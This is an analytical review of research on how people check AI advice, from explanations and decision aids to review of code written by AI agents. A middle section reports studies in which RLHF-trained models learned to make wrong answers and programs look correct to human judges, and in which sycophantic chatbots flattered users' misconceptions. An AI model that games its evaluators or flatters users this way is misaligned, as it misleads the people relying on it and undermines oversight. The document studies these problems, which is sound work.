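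Whether showing the reasons makes an answer easier to check also depends on the question. A valid route through a maze proves that there is a way out, but if the route shown is invalid, there may still be another. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the route to one exit isn't enough to check the answer. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only if they saw the shortest route to each of the three. Similarly, an analyst checking a claim that one supplier is the cheapest needs to see the other suppliers' prices too.

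Some answers can't be verified when the decision has to be made. Nobody can confirm today that a borrower will repay a loan, so an explanation can only show what the prediction was based on. Even when an explanation reveals bad reasoning, the answer may still be right, so the person checking it must solve the problem alone and saves no time.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. A proof that the AI constructs afterwards is useful if the reader can follow it. An exact list of the numbers inside a model doesn't help someone decide whether to approve a loan. A developer looking for faults in the model might prefer an accurate description of how it works, even if that is harder to follow.

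Even a poor adviser can improve a person's accuracy if the person can verify its answers well. In one example, an AI is right 10% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and the person can always tell whether the AI is right. If the person solves the problem alone whenever the AI is wrong, their accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. But they have to check every answer and still solve nine problems in ten. This takes less time than ignoring the AI only if a check takes less than a tenth as long as solving the problem.

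The pattern across the 29 tasks is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known, and it is easier to explain results than to predict them. They acknowledge that verification is a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgment. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard for judging whether explanations make checking easier. An explanation that halved checking time could be valuable even if people with the AI were no more accurate than the AI alone.

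### Easy decisions and hard ones

If Fok and Weld are right, highlighted words should help mainly when people can already judge the answer. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, gave 200 people short biographies and asked whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

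The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a share *a* of them chose the most popular answer, the difficulty was

1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8.

The 0.2 is the share of people who would choose each of the five professions if everyone guessed. A biography has a difficulty of 0.2 if 84% of people agreed on it, and 0.5 if 60% did.

Each participant saw 19 biographies with the AI's help, and the AI was wrong about five of them. On easy biographies, people shown highlights accepted fewer wrong answers than people who weren't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people shown highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers. If the AI highlights the word "university", someone who can see that the biography describes a surgeon may notice that the AI has given the word too much weight, but someone who can't decide between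 surgeon and professor may take the highlight as evidence for professor.

This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, in which explanations helped most on the largest mazes. But a large maze is hard because it takes a lot of work to solve, and showing the route removes most of that work. An ambiguous biography takes no more reading than a clear one, and highlighting its words doesn't make it less ambiguous.

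The evidence is only moderately strong. The researchers compared each group's answers with those people gave before they had any AI help. Wrong advice misled both groups, even on easy biographies, and the increase in wrong answers did not differ significantly between them at any level of difficulty. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore reflect differences between the groups. If the benefit is real, it is greatest on easy cases, where people have the least need for advice. Zhang and colleagues suggest using highlights where people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation.

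*Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance Using EEG* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment that measured brain activity. It analysed data from 34 people who identified objects in 240 blurred pictures. Participants had six seconds to choose from four options alone, then saw an AI's answer and chose again. The AI was right 80% of the time. In half of the trials, a heatmap on the picture also showed which areas had influenced the AI's answer.

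Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a task becomes more demanding, slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen, and alpha waves further back tend to weaken. The researchers divided theta power by alpha power to get an index of workload, then used a clustering algorithm to sort each person's pictures into high and low workload. This sorting matched their own classification of easy and hard pictures 79% of the time.

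On low-workload pictures, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On high-workload pictures, they followed the AI's mistakes much more often and did worse than the AI alone. They were not significantly more likely to accept its correct answers on these pictures, so they were not following it blindly. They changed their minds more readily but were bad at judging when to. The heatmaps made no significant difference for either kind of picture.

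A heatmap over a blurred photo of an animal shows where to look, which could help someone notice an ear or a tail. But it may highlight the same area whether the AI correctly identifies a cat or mistakes it for a dog, so the person still has to recognise the animal.

This experiment doesn't show that high workload causes overreliance, because a picture that is hard to recognise takes more effort and also leaves people without an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. The prescribing students who missed dangerous medicines had a lower workload, which also counts against a simple link between workload and overreliance. Because Zhang and colleagues measured workload before the AI's answer appeared, their results don't show whether a heatmap makes checking more or less demanding.

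### Explanations in professional work

The results from more realistic tasks are also mixed. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies, about a third of them on health care, with 19,774 participants in all. It concludes that explanations often make an AI more acceptable to people without making their decisions more accurate or helping them resist wrong advice.

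In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms with an AI. Heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged unnecessary diagnoses when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In another study, complex explanations added to the cognitive load of people choosing job applicants. Yet in an experiment with 220 psychiatrists, very simple explanations of wrong advice were the most misleading. A shorter explanation saves reading time but may leave out the detail that would reveal a mistake.

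Romeo and Conti did not combine the results statistically, and the studies differ too much in their tasks and explanations to show how often explanations fail. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives a rough count from 22 experiments. Measures meant to improve people's reliance on AI, including explanations, had a positive effect in seven experiments, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so professionals might respond differently.

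*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) studied 23 clinicians who treated cancer patients with COVID-19. The clinicians used a system that scored the severity of the infection to help them decide whether to admit each of ten fictional patients. For the first five patients, they saw only the score. For the other five, they also saw how previous patients with similar scores had fared, and which facts had raised or lowered this patient's score.

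Before the test, 21 of the 23 clinicians considered such explanations important, and most found the charts easy to read. But the explanations did not significantly increase their trust, satisfaction or understanding of how the system reached its scores. Some clinicians found that the system took more effort to use, and some took the explanation as support for what they already believed. Others found the explanation useful when they were unsure. Every clinician saw the patients in the same order, so practice or differences between the cases may have affected the comparison.

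The researchers designed two of the patients to expose a gap in the system. It considered how severe the infection was but not other emergencies, such as complications of chemotherapy, so it would wrongly have advised sending both patients home. A chart of the facts behind a score can't reveal this kind of mistake, because every fact on it may be correct. The clinician has to notice what the chart leaves out, just as the prescribing students had to notice when a warning was missing.

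Even an incomplete explanation can help if it gives people part of what they need to check the advice. de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people suggestions for finding the shortest path through a network or correcting spelling and grammar, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewest with full ones. This result is consistent with Fok and Weld's prediction that people would still benefit from seeing 90% of a route through a maze. In both tasks, people could recognise a good answer once they had the relevant details. People who enjoyed thinking hard benefited more, so the effort of using an explanation still seems to matter.

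### What a display needs to show

A display makes AI advice easier to check when it does some of the work of checking. The Recommender's graphs saved people from doing the arithmetic, and a highlighted route saves them from searching the maze. Highlighted words and heatmaps show what influenced the AI, but people must still read the whole review or recognise the blurred animal to tell whether the answer is right.

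The display also has to provide something to compare the advice with. Students could find the Recommender's mistakes because the list of conditions came from outside its calculation. Without that list, the graphs would have looked consistent even though they were sometimes wrong, and students would have had no sign of which times those were. When the aid recommends one of several options, the person also needs the same information about the rejected options as about the recommended one.

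A useful version of the simvastatin alert would therefore show the dose, when someone last confirmed that the patient was taking the drug, and which other antibiotics the patient could take. The doctor could see that the entry was eight months old and ask the patient about it. An alert that instead showed the name of its database and "high confidence" would be quicker to read but no easier to check. The doctor might reasonably follow more of the warnings if the database is usually right, but the alert would look the same even if the patient had stopped taking simvastatin months ago.

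Experts may need information in a form they already use. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that explains its heart diagnoses with diagrams of murmurs, which cardiologists can compare with what they hear through a stethoscope. Such a diagram is useful only to someone who can recognise a murmur, so a patient given the same detailed explanation would be unable to check it.

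## Answers and work from language models

An ordinary decision aid gives one piece of advice at a time, such as a drug alert or a recommended vehicle. A language model can return several paragraphs of advice, a program or, when it works as an agent, a finished task. One answer may contain a dozen claims, any of which could be wrong, and the wrong ones read as smoothly as the rest. A model can also write much faster than anyone can read.

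### One answer, five claims

Suppose the doctor asks a chatbot whether the patient can take clarithromycin with simvastatin, and gets a short paragraph containing five claims:

1. Clarithromycin raises the level of simvastatin in the blood.
2. The patient should therefore pause simvastatin during the course.
3. Another option is azithromycin, a related antibiotic that hardly interacts with simvastatin.
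4. Azithromycin works just as well against chest infections.
5. The usual adult dose of azithromycin is 500 mg once a day for three days.

A drug reference's page on clarithromycin can confirm the first two claims. The doctor needs another page for the third and fifth, and probably local guidelines for the fourth, because antibiotic resistance varies by location. The doctor also has to notice that the second and third claims are alternatives, since a patient who switches to azithromycin has little reason to pause simvastatin. The paragraph also omits that both antibiotics can disturb the heart's rhythm, which matters if this patient has a heart condition, and nothing in it would prompt the doctor to look for that risk.

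If an answer makes five claims and each independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Confirming the first claim raises this only to 0.95⁴, or about 81%. An answer with 20 such claims has about a 36% chance of being entirely right. In practice errors probably cluster, so a correct first claim is some evidence that the model is reliable on the subject. It is weak evidence for the last claim if the first is common knowledge and the last is a specific number. A doctor with time to check only one claim about a drug should probably look up the dose, where a mistake could do the most harm, even if another claim is easier to confirm.

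The quality of a language model's writing gives little help in choosing what to check. A colleague who wrote a report in a hurry often leaves clumsy sentences as well as wrong figures, but a language model can state a wrong dose in a clear sentence. The Recommender's wrong plans, by contrast, showed a missing symbol or a wrong number on the screen, which students could find.

### Whether people check the sources

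In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) tracked the eye movements of 96 students as they solved a work problem about after-sales rules in online shopping. The researchers randomly gave a third of the students ChatGPT, a third the Bing search engine without AI answers, and a third both. Students had up to 20 minutes for this problem and up to 10 for a similar one afterwards. The researchers told all of them to check relevant claims and revise their answers when necessary.

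| | Chatbot only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for both problems (minutes) | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Tried to check a claim against a second source | 25.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| Revised their answer | 31.3% | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| Cognitive load (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 3.91 | 3.48 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Score on the second problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

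Students with only the chatbot finished first, trusted their tool most and checked least. But they could not open outside web pages, so the researchers counted asking the chatbot for a second source as an attempt to check. Only a quarter of the students did this, and it is a poor substitute for an independent source. The score also included the quality of sources, which put this group at a disadvantage.

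The comparison between the other two groups is fairer, because both could open any page they liked. Students who also had the chatbot finished 2.3 minutes sooner and reported less load, yet they spent a larger share of their time looking at source information and scored higher on the second problem. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many students compared sources, or in how much effort they thought checking took. The chatbot may have reduced the work of searching and left students more time for the evidence. So having a chatbot doesn't necessarily make people check less, at least when they have been told to check and can also use a search engine.

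Even under those conditions, 22% of the students with both tools never compared two sources. People who use a chatbot at home or at work have no experimenter to remind them to check, so they probably check less than these students did. The people in the survey on hallucinations who said they always verify a language model's answers are very unlikely to have meant that they check every claim.

Among students with a search engine, those who compared independent sources tended to score higher on the second problem, while the number of sources they clicked on made no clear difference. Careful students may be better at both comparing sources and solving the problem, so Ma and colleagues can't say how much the comparing helped.

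### What researchers say about checking

Scientists who use AI have to check references, calculations and arguments that they did not produce themselves. Liu and Liu (2026), in *The impact of AI service quality on researchers' work wellbeing*, call the mental effort this takes "cognitive verification load". They surveyed 439 researchers in mainland China about this load, the quality of their AI tools, their trust in AI, their confidence in their research ability and their well-being at work.

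Researchers who rated their AI tools more highly tended to report less verification load (a correlation of −0.30), and those who reported less load tended to report greater well-being (−0.29). Both relationships are modest. A correlation of −0.30 means that differences in the rated quality of the tools account for about 9% of the differences in load.

Liu and Liu interpret their results to mean that better AI reduces the load of checking and that the lower load improves well-being. A survey that asks everyone once can show which ratings go together, but not which came first. They acknowledge that researchers who are already happy at work may give their tools better ratings. The type of work could also explain both ratings. Someone who uses AI to write short programs can run them to see whether they work, so they might report better tools and less load than someone who uses AI to interpret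 historical documents.

The statistical method, mediation analysis, does not solve this problem. It divides the relationship between two ratings into paths through other ratings, but the researcher has to assume the direction of each path. Liu and Liu adjusted for age, academic rank and discipline, which removes only the differences those categories capture. To test the chain, researchers could randomly assign people to a better or worse AI tool and measure how long they spend checking.

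The survey also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that relief from checking matters more than increased confidence. The estimated effect of better AI on well-being was 0.08 through lower load (interval 0.03 to 0.14) and 0.11 through confidence (−0.03 to 0.24). Only the first is clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two is not significant.

Better tools were associated with less load only among researchers who had at least average trust in AI. Liu and Liu think this is because people with little trust keep checking however good the tool is. Another possible explanation is that people with more trust report less load because they check less. The survey did not record how much they checked or how many errors they missed.

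### Wrong answers that look right

Errors in a language model's answer may be hard to spot not only because the writing is smooth, but also because of how the model was trained. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook mistakes, the training may reward an answer for looking right even when it is wrong.

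*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One chose between two possible answers to each question about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how often these judges accepted wrong work before and after the models were trained.

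| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments about such stories | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general ratings of chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their work more often. In the first row, judges were wrong on 58.5% of all the answers they saw, worse than the 50% error rate expected from random guessing.

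The judges tried at least as hard after the model's training as before. People judging stories used the full three minutes both times. People judging programs spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests of their own. Before training, an incorrect program usually failed the first of these tests, but afterwards incorrect programs could pass them all. The programs after training were also harder to read, so judges had to rely more on tests. In the rule for a single check, *c* stayed about the same while *d* fell.

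A later re-run casts doubt on why this happened. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer, so the model being trained could not learn to answer correctly. The model that predicted the ratings was never given the stories, so it could not have identified correct answers anyway.

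They repeated the training for the second row of the table with the full stories, a newer model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it did not earn higher rewards by becoming less accurate. So both the missing text and the older setup seem to have contributed to the original result.

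Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human judges. They found that the code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain that model. They accept that training on feedback can reward misleading answers. The 2024 experiment is still good evidence that people can try just as hard and catch fewer errors when wrong work looks better, but it is weak evidence that normal training produces such work, or produces it as often as the table suggests.

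An answer can also look right because it agrees with the user. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of sycophantic models and novices, compared a more flattering version of a chatbot with a less flattering one. On questions that contained a misconception, an AI judge rated the more flattering version more accurate in 23% of cases and the less flattering version more accurate in 68%. On open questions, the difference was not statistically significant. Flattery therefore harmed accuracy most when the user was already mistaken, which is also when disagreement would have been most useful as a reason to check.

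Training on preferences may not be the main source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed a small model through its stages of training. The share of its replies to open-ended questions that validated the user was 80.9% after training on example answers and 74.2% in the final version, after preference training. But preference training made the model worse on another set of questions, where the share of replies that accepted the user's framing rose from 73.7% to 84.2%.

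### When agents produce more than people can read

An agent can write a program while its supervisor is doing something else, but the supervisor then has to review the result. Suppose several agents finish an average of four changes an hour, and a reviewer takes an average of ten minutes to read each one. If both vary at random, the average time between the end of the agent's work and the end of the review is

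1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours,

where *μ* is the number of changes the reviewer can handle in an hour and *λ* is the number that arrive. With *μ* = 6 and *λ* = 4, that is half an hour. With five arrivals an hour it is a full hour, and with six the queue never stops growing. The reviewer could handle six arrivals an hour by spending only five minutes on each, which would cut the average delay to ten minutes. But a reviewer who skims will probably miss more errors.

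*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting them. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

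| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer more than doubled, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and could have come from AI or from something else. The median size of a change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

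The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and its reviewers to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many as before without comment. We estimate from the table that the number of pull requests no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Opening a change is also only weak evidence of careful reading, because of the "looking-but-not-seeing" problem. But it is hard to see how people could have read twice as many changes, and larger ones, with the same care. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance than the same developers' other work, after adjusting for size. They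 drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers had more to work through, not that the code was worse.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier work (reverts) did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and reverts are a poor measure of whether code that works today will be hard to maintain. The total number of pull requests also grew a lot, so even a constant share means more reverts to deal with.

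Other projects show less human review too, although the records are harder to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with visible AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

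*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted open-source pull requests closed without an explicit review. With AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI. Project owners may have looked at some of these changes without recording a review, but newcomers' changes would normally need more attention than those of people who know the code well.

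Developers also use AI to review the work. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% to decide which changes needed their attention. Between 13% and 23% had let it write review comments by itself. But 89% also checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, so using AI for review gave them something else to verify. Only 1% had no experience of AI review, so the survey represents people who had already adopted it. Interviews suggest they may have done so because the number of pull requests was growing.

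About 14% of those surveyed had agents assign review work to other agents. Someone who supervises several agents has the same problem as Mitchell's operators with four aircraft, who often did not notice that one was waiting for them. But an unapproved program can usually wait without harm, while a waiting aircraft misses its target. The pressure on the supervisor therefore comes mostly from the queue, and the easiest way to shorten it is to approve things. Approval counts can show when this might be happening, but not whether a reviewer approved something because it looked fine or because they were tired.

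### How much of the extra work reaches users

If people have to review, test and release whatever AI produces, faster writing should increase finished output much less than it increases the amount written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

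With all types of AI tools combined, developers recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of related changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. Agents that work alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, describes how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort, and higher values mean that more code can make up for less effort. They estimate a *σ* of 0.25. To see what that implies, suppose a single stage gives equal weight to code, *X*, and human effort, *H*:

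output = (½*X*^*ρ* + ½*H*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ* = −3.

If *X* and *H* both start at 1 and the amount of code triples, output rises by only about 24%. Unless people put in more effort, even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26%. If *σ* were 1, the formula would become √(*XH*), and tripling the code would raise output by 73%.

The human effort in this model includes deciding what to build, testing it and preparing the release, as well as review, and the data don't show how much time each takes. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to, so counting releases may understate the gain. The researchers found more new apps in some of the largest app stores but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. The extra apps could have been poor, or people could take time to find them, and faster review would not help with either.

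Science may face a similar bottleneck if AI suggests ideas faster than people can test them, because an experiment can take months however quickly somebody thought of it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. That is an opinion, and a longer list of untested ideas is no burden if most of them were never worth testing.

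### Whether better models need less review

The evidence from He's company supports two opposite conclusions. Changes took longer to get through, and the company kept up by letting many of them skip human review, so human review was limiting its output. Yet the share of changes that were reverted stayed flat as human review became less common and less thorough, so much of that review may have been unnecessary. Demirer and colleagues also expect review to limit output less if future tools write code that needs less of it.

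How much better a model must be to keep total checking time from rising depends on how much more work people ask of it. In Lijo's example, an error rate of 10% justified about 12 minutes of checking per task. Suppose a better model halves the error rate to 5% and people complete three tasks for every one before. The best checking time falls to about 9 minutes per task, but the total rises from 12 minutes to 27. To keep the total at 12 minutes, the error rate would have to fall to about 2%. If it fell to 1%, the total would be about two and a half minutes.

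Better models could therefore increase or reduce the burden. The calculation assumes that errors stay equally easy to find, so it is too optimistic if the obvious ones disappear first. It also treats every task as the same size, but the changes at He's company nearly doubled in length. However, AI reviewers may take over some of the checking, and software can already check a formal mathematical proof without anyone reading it.

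The evidence that review was a bottleneck at the company is stronger than the evidence that less review was safe. The researchers could count delays and missing reviews directly, whereas the case for safety rests mostly on reverts and quick bug fixes, which reflect some of the faults that people notice soonest. But the evidence of a bottleneck comes from one company that gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and a public target, and another company might have less to review or more people to do it.

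A company also needs some human review to find out whether it can safely review less. If reviewers stop reading most changes because the model seems reliable, they will have fewer chances to notice when it gets worse or people start giving it harder work.

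## Ways to lower the burden and what they cost

A reviewer who doesn't have time to check everything can check fewer things or check each one faster. Designers can also try to make reviewers think harder, for example with warnings or bonuses, which have had mixed results. A fair test of any of these remedies has to measure how much wrong advice people still follow, how much good advice they now reject, and how much time and effort they spend. Many experiments report only some of these.

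### Making people think first

A person who sees an AI's answer straight away may never form an opinion of their own, so some designers delay the advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this in three experiments. People looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether each pair showed the same man. The AI was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

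In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed the key for 27% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two halves. People seem to have pressed it when they were unsure, and they then tended to follow the answer whether it was right or wrong. When they didn't press it, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but made more mistakes on pairs that the AI had right.

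In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. They asked for it on 12.6% of pairs, probably when they doubted the AI, and were less likely to follow the AI's answer on those pairs. When the AI was right, they were less accurate on pairs where they asked for the score than on pairs where they didn't. The score may not have caused these errors, because they may have asked for it on harder pairs.

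In the third experiment, 86 people answered some pairs before seeing any advice. They saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their minds. When advice appeared immediately, people followed 21 wrong answers and rejected 56 right ones per 1,000 pairs. With the delay, they followed 9 and rejected 40. But on another 19 pairs per 1,000, their first answer was the same mistake the AI had made, so they saw no advice and had no reason to look again. Total errors per 1,000 pairs were 68 with the delay and 77 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the delay, people's final answers also repeated more of the AI's mistakes (28 instead of 21).

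The delay also gave people less to read, because Kokje and colleagues' figures imply that advice appeared for only about 15% of pairs. More than a third of that advice was wrong, because people usually agreed with the AI when it was right and so didn't see its advice. People who see an AI's answers only when they disagree with it may therefore think it is much less accurate than it is. Even when the AI correctly contradicted them, people kept their own answer about 40% of the time.

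Another way to make people think is a cognitive forcing function, which makes them stop and reason before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this on writing tasks, such as analysing a long list of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some of the 214 participants answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Others answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third group answered both sets, and a control group answered neither.

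The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and they did not increase cognitive load. Combining the two sets did not help further and may have been worse than using one. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. The questions about assumptions may have worked better because people can compare an assumption with what they asked for, whereas a "what if" question is about a draft that doesn't exist. Ghosh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the interruptions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating. A company that chose its forcing questions based on which ones employees liked could therefore end up with less effective ones.

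### Disclaimers, highlights and missing answers

Changing the text of a language model's answer is simpler than changing when it appears. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to the text in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

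One group got ordinary advice. Another got the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth got an argument without its conclusion, or a calculation without its last step, and had to work out the answer the advice supported.

On the logic questions, all three changes made people less likely to follow harmful advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved what the researchers call appropriate reliance, the rate at which people follow helpful advice divided by the rate at which they follow harmful advice. This ratio can rise even when people's decisions don't improve. If people follow 80% of helpful advice and 60% of harmful advice, the ratio is 1.33. If they become more suspicious and follow 40% and 20%, it rises to 2, but with equal amounts of helpful and harmful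 advice they still make the right choice 60% of the time. The disclaimer does seem to have improved decisions, since Bo and colleagues found that it made people less likely both to follow harmful advice and to reject helpful advice.

The evidence for the disclaimer is weak. The result was only just significant (p = 0.04), the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, and the disclaimer did not have the same benefit on the jar task. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. The disclaimer was identical on every answer, so people couldn't use it to identify the wrong ones. They might also stop noticing it after a week, as they do with other repeated warnings.

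The words highlighted in red are not necessarily the ones to check, because a model's uncertainty may be high for the choice between "roughly" and "about" but low for a wrong dose. In the jar task, highlighting also made people less willing to adopt good estimates in full. Withholding the answer made people rely more on themselves in both tasks, but they needed significantly more time, and in the jar task they also ignored more good advice. Some may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

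People were also poor judges of how they had used the advice. Their confidence tended to rise more after a wrong decision about whether to follow it than after a right one. They answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly alone and 46.1% with advice. If they had always known whether to trust themselves or the model, they would have reached 62.1%.

### Advice that is sometimes withheld

An AI can spare people some checks by abstaining, or giving no answer, usually in cases where its answer is likely to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested how people respond to such a system. In the experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card, each with two good options and two or three bad ones. People chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

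Roughly half of the participants got advice on every decision. The rest saw the message "No advice available" instead of advice on two decisions, chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice, self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
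| Accepted advice, everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Reported burden (1 to 5), self-rated experts | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Reported burden (1 to 5), everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The self-rated experts were the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill highest. The change in their acceptance differed significantly from the change among the other participants, whose acceptance fell slightly but not significantly. How well people chose before seeing advice did not predict how they responded to the missing advice, so their opinion of their own skill seems to have mattered more than their actual skill.

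Sometimes withholding advice mainly kept the experts from losing interest in it. Among experts whose first choice was bad, acceptance of the advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always gave advice, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes gave none. The researchers attribute this to the lower burden, but in their own analysis burden accounted for only an estimated 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of difference. They also measured burden at the end, when the experts already knew how they had responded to the advice.

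All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results can't show whether abstention helps people catch errors. They do show that an aid can lose an expert's attention without making a mistake. In practice an aid would try to withhold its worst answers, but someone would then have to work out those answers without it.

Suppose the analyst's aid supplies 100 sales figures, ten of them wrong, and each uncaught error wastes two hours. If the analyst spends five minutes checking each figure and catches two-thirds of the errors, the checks and the remaining errors take up an average of 900 minutes in total. If the aid instead withholds 20 figures, including six of the wrong ones, only 5% of the other 80 are wrong. Checking one of those would save four minutes on average, less than the five minutes it takes, so the analyst does better to accept all 80 and lose 480 minutes to errors. But if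 compiling each missing figure takes half an hour, with a 5% chance of a mistake, the 20 missing figures add another 720 minutes. The total is then 1,200 minutes, 300 more than when the aid supplied every figure.

An aid that supplied the same 20 figures but marked them as doubtful would reduce the total to 820 minutes, because the analyst could check the figures instead of working them out. Abstention is therefore most useful when people can do the withheld cases quickly, or when a wrong answer would mislead them even if it were marked as doubtful.

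### Automating some cases and assisting with others

With abstention, a person still decides every case. Selective automation lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. Choosing how confident the AI must be to decide a case alone is difficult because people may work differently once they get only the hard cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for calculating this threshold from one experiment and tested the method's predictions in another.

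The task was to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o gave each statement a probability *x* of being true. The researchers used known answers to adjust these probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements with an *x* of 0.7 were true. An AI that picks the more likely answer is then right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.

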